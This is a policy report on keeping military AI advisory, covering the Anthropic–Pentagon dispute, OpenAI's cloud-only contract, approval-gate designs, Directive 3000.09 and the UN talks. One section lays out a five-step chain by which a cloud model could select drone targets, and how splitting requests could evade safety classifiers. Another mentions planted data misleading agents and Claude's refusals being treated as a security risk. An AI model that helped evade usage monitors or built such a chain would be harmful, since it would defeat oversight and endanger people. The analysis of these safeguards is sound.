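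Keeping driverless cars off the road can also lead to deaths if they are safer than the people they replace. In its letter, Waymo claims that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. The comparison is the company's own and applies to the places where it chooses to operate. But if it is roughly right, a rule that barred these cars from running without a human driver would leave more people injured. Keeping an autonomous weapon out of use may also lead to deaths among the soldiers it would have protected, but the weapon's purpose is still to harm the people it is used against.

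Setting off from rest is the closest thing a car does to pulling a trigger. A stationary car seldom hurts anyone by waiting a few more seconds, but one that sets off at the wrong moment can crush a person its sensors have missed. A designer could therefore let the car brake on weak evidence without asking anyone, whereas Uber's car needed too much confirmation first. Before the car moves again, the designer could require much better evidence and, after a collision, usually a person's consent. Cruise's car needed too little confirmation before it set off.

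## Military AI limited to advice: approval gates and cloud-only deployment

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. That text affects a battle only if a person acts on it or an engineer connects the model to machinery. An army that wants a model's advice but does not want it to fire weapons has to prevent that connection, and some ways of doing so are much more reliable than others.

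### Four degrees of exclusion

The table runs from the weakest exclusion to the strongest.

| Degree | How it works | Who can undo it | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | The user agrees not to use the model for a certain purpose | The user, by breaking the promise, or both parties, by changing the contract | Only from a leak or the user's own records, because the system looks the same either way |
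| A software gate | The model can propose an action, but a program holds it until a person approves | Whoever administers the program, perhaps by changing one setting | By testing the running version and reading its logs, then testing again after each update |
| No interface to weapons | No program or cable carries the model's output to a weapon | An engineer who writes a connecting program, or a person who copies the output across | By tracing every connection from the model's network |
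| No suitable hardware | The weapon's own computer cannot run the model | Whoever rebuilds the weapon | By opening the weapon |

The two restrictions differ mainly in how much work it takes to undo them. A commander can break a promise in a moment without altering the system. Refitting a thousand drones with new computers takes months, and an inspector could find the invoices and the altered aircraft.

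Even the stronger degrees have gaps. If a clerk copies coordinates from the model's screen into a gun's computer without examining them, the network diagram shows no interface, but the model has still aimed the gun. The fourth degree only keeps a particular program off a particular machine, so a small drone that cannot run a large language model may still carry a cheap module that follows a target, as many do in Ukraine.

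### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, relied on the military's promise to follow its terms of use, which for the military version always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The best record of its dispute with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

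Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms. Once a model was on the department's systems, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what users asked it. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous weapon, the company would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he considered today's models too unreliable to run them. He said the Pentagon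 had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability.

Pentagon officials replied that their rules already forbade both uses and that people remained in the loop for lethal decisions, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. This overstates the rules, since the department's policy on autonomous weapons requires reviews and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them. Even if the officials were right, the two sides would still have disagreed about who could change the rule later, because the Pentagon can revise its own policy alone but would need Anthropic's consent to revise a contract.

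The Pentagon had reasonable grounds for refusing to give a supplier that power. Elected officials answer for military decisions, and Amodei accepted that the department makes them. The restriction was also vague. For example, it was unclear whether a model that helped a Patriot crew sort radar tracks in automatic mode would count as part of an autonomous weapon. During a war, the Pentagon would not want to wait for a company's lawyers to decide.

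Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. This would have given the company an approval gate that no army could sensibly depend on in combat. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

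Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or perhaps invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, saying the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

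### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, which nobody had shown. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery.

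On 25 September, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation, made under the second law, by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

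The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. They probably occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin noted was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the fear behind the ruling is reasonable, because a planner who relies on a model needs to know in advance what it will refuse to do.

The ruling discourages suppliers from training refusals into their models, even though a trained refusal is a firmer limit than a promise because the user cannot simply ignore it. The majority treated the possibility of such refusals as a security risk, which gives the Pentagon another reason to exclude a supplier that builds them in.

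On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the Pentagon can still use the second to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that rely on Claude remain exposed.

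Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. The same article, citing CNBC, reported that the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

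### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company lists three "red lines", including that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

The contract itself is narrower. It allows "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording that Anthropic had rejected. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. In the published extract, however, the only dated reference to weapons policy is in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control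 has no date, so a lawyer could argue that the limit changes with the policy.

OpenAI conceded more in the wording than Anthropic had been willing to, but kept more control over the system. The model runs only on cloud servers, and OpenAI operates the safety software around it, including classifiers that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and the company can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, and judging by the facts in Lin's order, Anthropic did so. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's arrangements as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not neutral, since he was a rival who had just lost the business.

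Michael had objected to Anthropic partly because it might alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the military is using the model, so the Pentagon accepted OpenAI having a power that it had wrongly attributed to Anthropic. Michael could reply that OpenAI was less likely to use that power against an operation because it had agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes.

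### Can a model in the cloud run a weapon?

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon "would require edge deployment", meaning a copy of the model on the weapon's own computer. This is true of a weapon that has to work without a communications link. A drone whose signal is jammed also loses access to a model in a data centre, and would have to finish the attack with the software it carries.

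A cloud model is also too slow to steer a drone. Suppose that sending the model a picture and getting an answer takes two seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 metres in that time, so it would miss a moving car if it waited for instructions before each turn.

Choosing a target, however, can take a single answer. In two-second turns, a drone that circles for ten minutes could ask about 300 pictures, one after another. With a working link, a chain of ordinary programs could do the rest:

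1. The drone sends a picture to a military server.
2. A program on the server asks the cloud model which vehicle looks most like a rocket launcher and where it is in the picture.
3. The model returns a position.
4. A second program sends that position to the drone, where it replaces the pilot's cursor.
5. The drone's guidance module locks on and strikes, even if the link fails on the way down.

This chain is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because nobody has to intervene after activation and the definition does not require target selection to happen on board. Cloud-only deployment does not prevent such a chain, even though it breaks OpenAI's red line and, depending on what policy requires, perhaps its contract.

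OpenAI's classifiers and staff would have to stop it. The second step would reach them as a question about vehicles in a photograph, which an intelligence analyst might ask for an innocent reason. They might not detect that a program had sent the question or where the answer went next. Engineers could make detection harder by splitting the task, with one request to describe each vehicle, another to compare the descriptions, and ordinary code to convert the result into a position. The statement does not specify how many requests the cleared staff review, or whether they can track an answer after it leaves OpenAI's servers.

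A cloud model could also help build an autonomous weapon, for example by writing the recognition software for a drone. That software would run on the drone without further contact with OpenAI. It is unclear whether this would count as directing a weapon.

Cloud deployment makes misuse easier to detect and stop. OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns, such as the same question arriving every two seconds all night, and can switch off access. Anthropic could do neither with the models it had delivered. Cloud deployment with monitoring is therefore stronger than a promise alone, but it falls well short of the fourth degree of exclusion, because the model's answers can still reach the weapon even though the model doesn't run on it.

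To close that gap, the Pentagon would have to keep the model's network disconnected from any network that carries commands to weapons. That would be difficult because the department is building what it calls an "interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management and targeting. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as databases and other programs. If one of those tools can send orders to a weapon, the agent has an interface to that weapon. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised in June 2026 to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

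### Designs in which the model can only advise

Several proposals from 2026 would put the limit in the software around the model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, begin with the Anthropic dispute but worry more about the supplier than about the army. They fear that a company could shape military decisions through refusals, updates or threats to withdraw. They want the state to keep "decision sovereignty", which includes control over which model handles a task, what the system refuses, what it records and who gives final approval.

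In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models produce "structured outputs, not executable commands". State-owned software checks each output against the rules for its intended use, people review it at fixed points, and only authorised officials can turn it into an operational decision. A model's output can never directly trigger force, a requirement Wei and Shu call "non-self-execution". They recognise that a person in the loop may have authority only in name, so reviewers must be able to reject a recommendation without disrupting the work and to see which model and data produced it. Difficult cases go to someone more senior.

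The state could also replace one model with another at short notice. This protects an army from a supplier that withdraws during a war, but it also lets the state get round a supplier's limits easily. If one model refused to rank people as targets, the software could send the request to a model that would. The approval gate would then depend on the state's own rules, which the state can rewrite. Wei and Shu keep the internal mechanisms secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders would have trouble checking the gate.

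*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating program divides an officer's request among specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. The agents may assess threats, rank targets and suggest countermeasures, but they may not carry out offensive actions on their own. Any recommendation that would affect a weapon system must pass a gate where a human decides. The agents' freedom also depends on the task. For example, they can compile logistics reports fairly independently, but in combat they may only issue alerts and suggestions.

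This seems to be the second degree of exclusion, not the third, because an approved recommendation can still affect a weapon. A fault in the gate, or a change to its settings, could therefore open a path from the AI to the weapon. An attacker may not need to open that path, since a false report planted in the data could lead to a persuasive recommendation that the officer approves. Braga and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time when the agents lacked adequate safeguards.

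A third proposal would have software check legal authority when an AI agent acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that would tie each agent, including autonomous weapons, to a legally responsible person, and a program that would compare the agent's actions with machine-readable legal terms. Such a check could keep up with fast machines, but people would have to write the relevant law in a form that a program can apply. Writing such rules is much easier for a boundary on a map than for a judgement about whether a strike is proportionate.

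None of these designs comes with test results. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. The designs show where a human decision might go, but not how well people would make it.

### When the advice has already chosen the target

The main objection to all these gates is that they come too late, after software has done most of the targeting. Suppose software looks at 500 vehicles, describes each one and shows an officer the five that best match a rocket launcher. The officer can refuse any of the five, but he has not seen the other 495, and he bases his command on the software's descriptions. If a description fails to mention a red cross on a roof, it gives him no reason to look for one.

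Speed makes this worse because officers have less time to review each target when software proposes more of them. Suppose five officers each work an eight-hour shift, for a total of 2,400 minutes. If their staff propose 60 targets, each target can get 40 minutes of review, but if software proposes 1,200, each gets two minutes, even though the approval gate is working as designed. An officer who spends longer on each target creates a queue, and his superiors may see him as the obstacle the software was meant to remove.

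The direct evidence for this objection is thin. Neither Wei and Shu nor Braga and colleagues report how long people take to approve a model's recommendations or how often they accept them. The closest evidence in the earlier cases comes from the Patriot crews, who had seconds to question a display they had learned to trust. But the Patriot is a different kind of system, and its crews had less time than most planned strikes allow. The Pentagon evidently takes the risk seriously. In its revised targeting doctrine, it anticipates AI initiating actions under human monitoring but also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

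Braga and colleagues propose measuring two things in a simulated exercise: the time to approval and the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that people reject. Both would be useful, but the override rate is easy to misread. Consider two systems that each make 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Share of errors the reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors that get through |
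|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 5 | All | 0.5% | 0 |
| Poor software, hurried reviewers | 50 | One in ten | 0.5% | 45 |

If the reviewers reject only errors, the two systems have the same override rate, but reviewers in the second would approve 45 attacks on the wrong target. An army could tell the systems apart by running an exercise in which nobody can fire, planting recommendations it knows are wrong, and counting how many the reviewers reject. This would test whether the reviewers are really deciding, which inspecting the software could not show.

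Reviewers are likely to catch more errors if they have evidence that did not come from the model. An officer who reads only the model's summary can judge only whether it sounds plausible. To check the target itself, the officer has to open the original image or ask a second team to look at it. This takes time, so an army that wants targets checked this way has to employ more reviewers or limit how many targets the software may propose.

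Defenders of advisory systems reply that people also make terrible mistakes without AI and software could prevent some of them. Several targeting experts in the Bloomberg report hoped that more AI would reduce errors. One possibility was to compare proposed targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. At the time, the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The report does not attribute that strike to AI. A map check might catch such an error if the map marked the school and somebody acted on the warning.

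The reply is strongest for tools that can only raise objections. If a map check wrongly flags a barracks as a school, an officer loses a few minutes. If it misses a real school, the planners are no worse off than without it, unless they have started checking less carefully because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes. A tool that proposes targets is riskier, because each false match presents an officer with something that nobody might otherwise have considered attacking. An army could adopt tools that raise objections without adopting tools that propose targets, and use the planted errors to test whether its planners had become careless.

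## US policy on autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it in 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although people often think it does one or the other. A Pentagon official said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

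### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this central clause almost unchanged, and neither version defines "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgment by approving one shot, or by choosing an area and a type of target several hours earlier.

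The directive's requirements depend on whether a weapon is autonomous, as defined in the first section, or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group might be a particular formation of tanks, but the 2023 version makes clear that it cannot be a class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model.

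Under the directive's definition, even a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, and determine "when to fire", provided that the operator chooses what it attacks. The tank gun from the first section would qualify even if it were wired to fire when the loader reported "up", because the commander would still have chosen the target. Safety engineers would presumably reject that gun, but it would not break any clearly stated rule about human judgement in the directive.

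A Ukrainian drone that follows the vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, even after it loses its link to the pilot, because the definition covers terminal guidance. A drone that flies to an area and attacks whatever looks like a rocket launcher is autonomous. The Air Force's uncrewed jets could fall into either class. They are semi-autonomous if the pilot orders each shot at a particular aircraft, but autonomous if "pilot-defined parameters" means a type of target within an area.

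### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the design allows human judgement, that testing is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

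Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though they still have to meet the directive's other requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
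- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming

The last three exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment. Autonomous weapons that select people as targets therefore need the senior review, but the directive does not forbid them.

Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption, since it defends bases against missiles while an operator watches. Restricting targets to equipment would not have prevented the 2003 shootdowns, because the system misclassified both aircraft as missiles, and an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

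The service that wants a weapon usually makes the first decision on whether it is exempt. The service must document its reasoning and can ask a working group of officials for advice. It must also decide whether a modified weapon needs a new review, which depends on whether the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. For example, new mission software that changed what an uncrewed jet would attack might require a new review even if the airframe stayed the same. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change.

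The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review altogether in cases of "urgent military need", if one of the reviewers requests it. Under the 2012 version, such a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but another paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review every such weapon.

Outsiders have little evidence of how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks, cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. It also reported that when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official said he could not comment on individual weapons. The military services may have proposed few autonomous weapons, found most of them exempt, or had some reviewed in secret.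 The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and each has very different implications for how well the directive works.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly through ethical principles, a flow chart and the new working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Some of the smaller changes do affect who decides what:

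| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the time its commander and operator intended | It also stays within the intended area and other limits |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Defence without senior review | Bases and vehicles with people aboard | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well |
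| Meaning of "target selection" | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |

Removing the rule on lost links probably changes less than it seems to. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review under the 2023 definitions. But an engineer now has to work this out from the definitions, whereas the 2012 version stated the requirement in one sentence.

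The 2023 definition of "target selection" moves the term from command towards targeting. Under the 2012 definition, an operator who selected a target had determined that the weapon should attack it. Under the new one, the operator identifies the target "for engagement", which could more easily describe someone confirming that the vehicle on a screen is a tank. The drafters may not have intended any difference, since "for engagement" still implies a decision to attack.

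They also dropped "human" from "human operator" in the definitions. This has no practical effect, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Under the American safety guidance for uncrewed vehicles, by contrast, software can control a weapon.

### The design demands, one by one

Most of the directive's design demands concern what the operator sees and what limits the weapon observes. None of them corresponds exactly to one of the functions in a firing sequence, but each bears mainly on one:

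| Demand in the 2023 version | Function | What engineers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gets clear feedback on the system's status | Readiness | What counts as ready, and whether "ready" and "armed" look different |
| The interface shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs | Command | Whether giving the order to fire is one of the operator's actions |
| The operator has clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Arming | How many steps arming takes, and whether one fault could bypass them all |
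| The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Actuation | How the weapon measures those limits, and what "stop" means for a missile in flight |
| The design takes account of risks to non-targets (for weapons under senior review) | Targeting | What the software must recognise, and how certain it must be |

The 2023 version of the directive added the requirement about the operator's and the system's actions. This requirement addresses what went wrong when a Patriot officer ordered his launchers to ready without meaning them to fire. A compliant interface would have had to show that the system would fire by itself, but it would not have needed a separate firing switch.

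The directive covers arming least. The 2012 version required "safeties" without describing them, and the 2023 version refers engineers to the military's general safety standard. Neither version requires separate messages to arm and fire a weapon. That rule appears only in the safety guidance, where a programme can depart from it.

The requirement on time and area comes closest to a physical limit on autonomy. If a commander intends a drone to finish its attack within ten seconds of losing its link and it cannot, the directive requires it to break off or get further instructions. Without a link, it can only break off. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could instead let the drone hunt for up to an hour over 20 square kilometres.

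Testing covers every step in the sequence. Weapons have to work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them. After a software change, testers look for new "operating states", such as armed or idle, and check how the weapon behaves in each. They may have to repeat the full operational tests if the change affects which states the weapon can move between. This should expose an update that lets a robot go from driving to firing without being armed first. It might not have exposed the Patriot problem, because commanders put the launchers on standby without changing any software.

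The directive also calls for training that teaches operators what a weapon can and cannot do. This supports the tracing condition, but the services decide the training's length and content. Much of the Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the machine.

### What happened in 2026

No revised directive had become public by 4 December 2026, three months after the President's deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. The 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine. The other main changes of 2026 follow in chronological order.

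In January, the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In April, it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what the armed forces attack. The Pentagon did not announce the new edition, which is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June, in the article carried by NDTV.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move towards systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also suggests that fast-moving wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast appears in a chapter about the future and does not itself authorise any weapon. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous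 ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

On 5 June, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. It also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, so part of the policy may stay secret.

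The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the clause on human judgement. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals, so people would remain in authority over the weapons but would not have to approve each attack. The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A weapon would meet that definition even if its supervisor could intervene only after it had started to act. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that forces depend on, a response to disputes like the one with Anthropic.

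On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and supply drones and robots for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The United States last created a command of this rank in 2019, for space.

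*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set out the timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send Trump their choice for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but the memo states that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that support in the annual defence bill was doubtful.

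The new Autonomous Warfare Command would expose a gap in the 2023 directive. The directive applies to the whole department, but it makes the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons properly and submitting them for review. It does not name the new command, which did not exist at the time but would have "service-like authorities" to develop weapons. Adding one line to the directive could fix this. Until then, officials could disagree about who has to ask for a review.

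### Is a human always in the loop?

When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "do not autonomously select or strike targets". These statements are compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future practice, but then "always" covers only practice to date.

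The statement also goes beyond the directive, which provides for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The armed forces may choose not to use AI in that way, but that choice would be easier to reverse than a rule. The statement's meaning also depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers "critical". If the critical decision is approving a list of target types in advance, no one needs to be present when the weapon fires.

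In 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Pentagon's directive makes no such promise and describes how officials can approve the weapons. The two positions differ partly because the countries use different definitions. The American definition of an autonomous weapon would include a British defensive system that selects and engages targets within parameters set by people, though a minister could honestly say that such a system was not fully autonomous. The directive gives more information about what the armed forces may build, but the British statement is a commitment that voters can hold ministers to.

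### The case for flexibility

The best argument against requiring a person to approve every shot is that a crew cannot examine each missile or drone in time during a massed attack. This is the argument for Patriot's automatic mode, and the directive already allows for it by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The argument supports an exception for defence, but not looser rules for a weapon sent to find and kill people.

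A broader argument is that the United States must keep up with its enemies. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, striking a target with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, so flying a thousand at once would take 3,000 to 6,000. Most of those people would not be needed if software did more of the work. The paper warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from each attack. But it also says that nobody has fielded true autonomy for a whole mission, and that Russia has only come closest. The second statement fits the reports from Ukraine better and makes the need to keep up less urgent.

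CSIS nevertheless wants to broaden the directive so that any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself counts as an autonomous weapon. It argues that the decision to kill is increasingly made in software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, so a review of each drone would miss it. This seems right, and the change would clearly cover the chain from a cloud model to a drone in the previous section. The existing definition arguably covers that chain already, but the directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", and an agency could claim this exclusion for its targeting software.

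The new definition would still exclude software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, however little time the officer has to decide. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also argues for updating the existing definitions, but not for replacing them.

The Pentagon has tried to speed up other reviews. A 2026 memo on defences against drones, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally allows ten days for legal reviews. Services need not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, which sensibly avoids duplicate work. But officials must justify every refusal in writing, and the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, so an official who is unsure may find it easier to approve.

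### The case for a law

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but only Congress can repeal a law. This matters most for the clause on human judgement, which a future secretary could delete without a vote in Congress. A law would also give Congress firmer grounds for demanding records of reviews and waivers.

The Pentagon's internal guidance appears to have limited force. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.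 Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo with less authority than a directive. But the 2023 directive relies on closely related principles for its own rules on AI, so neglecting the memo's principles probably weakens the directive too.

Defenders of the present system reply that a law would soon be out of date, but the Pentagon's record weakens their argument. The Pentagon took more than ten years to produce what Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, called the first major update, and it has made nothing public since the September deadline. Yearly reviews would make the policy easier to adapt, if they take place.

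A law could also be as vague as the directive. If Congress enacted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", officials would still decide what was appropriate. A law requiring a person to approve every shot would have to exempt defence against massed attacks and define approval. Without a definition, an officer with two minutes per target, or a pilot looking at a symbol marked "hostile", could comply with the law's wording while deciding very little.

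A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). Such rules bind the Pentagon only after both chambers pass them and they become law. A separate Senate bill, described in the section on nuclear weapons, would keep AI out of nuclear launches but not affect other weapons.

The most useful provision would probably be a yearly public count of how many autonomous weapons the senior officials had reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted, and how many waivers the deputy secretary had granted. It would not delay any weapon and would reveal little to an enemy. If officials reviewed no weapons while the budget for autonomous systems grew, Congress would know from the count that the exemptions were covering nearly everything. According to CSIS, the Pentagon unit that coordinates work on autonomous systems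 had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025 and asked for about $54 billion for 2027.

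## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the November 2026 decision

A law passed by Congress would bind only the United States. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss rules for many armies. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that describes autonomous weapons and how people should control them. In November they had to decide whether to turn it into law, and gave themselves until 2028.

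### A convention that runs on consensus

The 1980 convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. It has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

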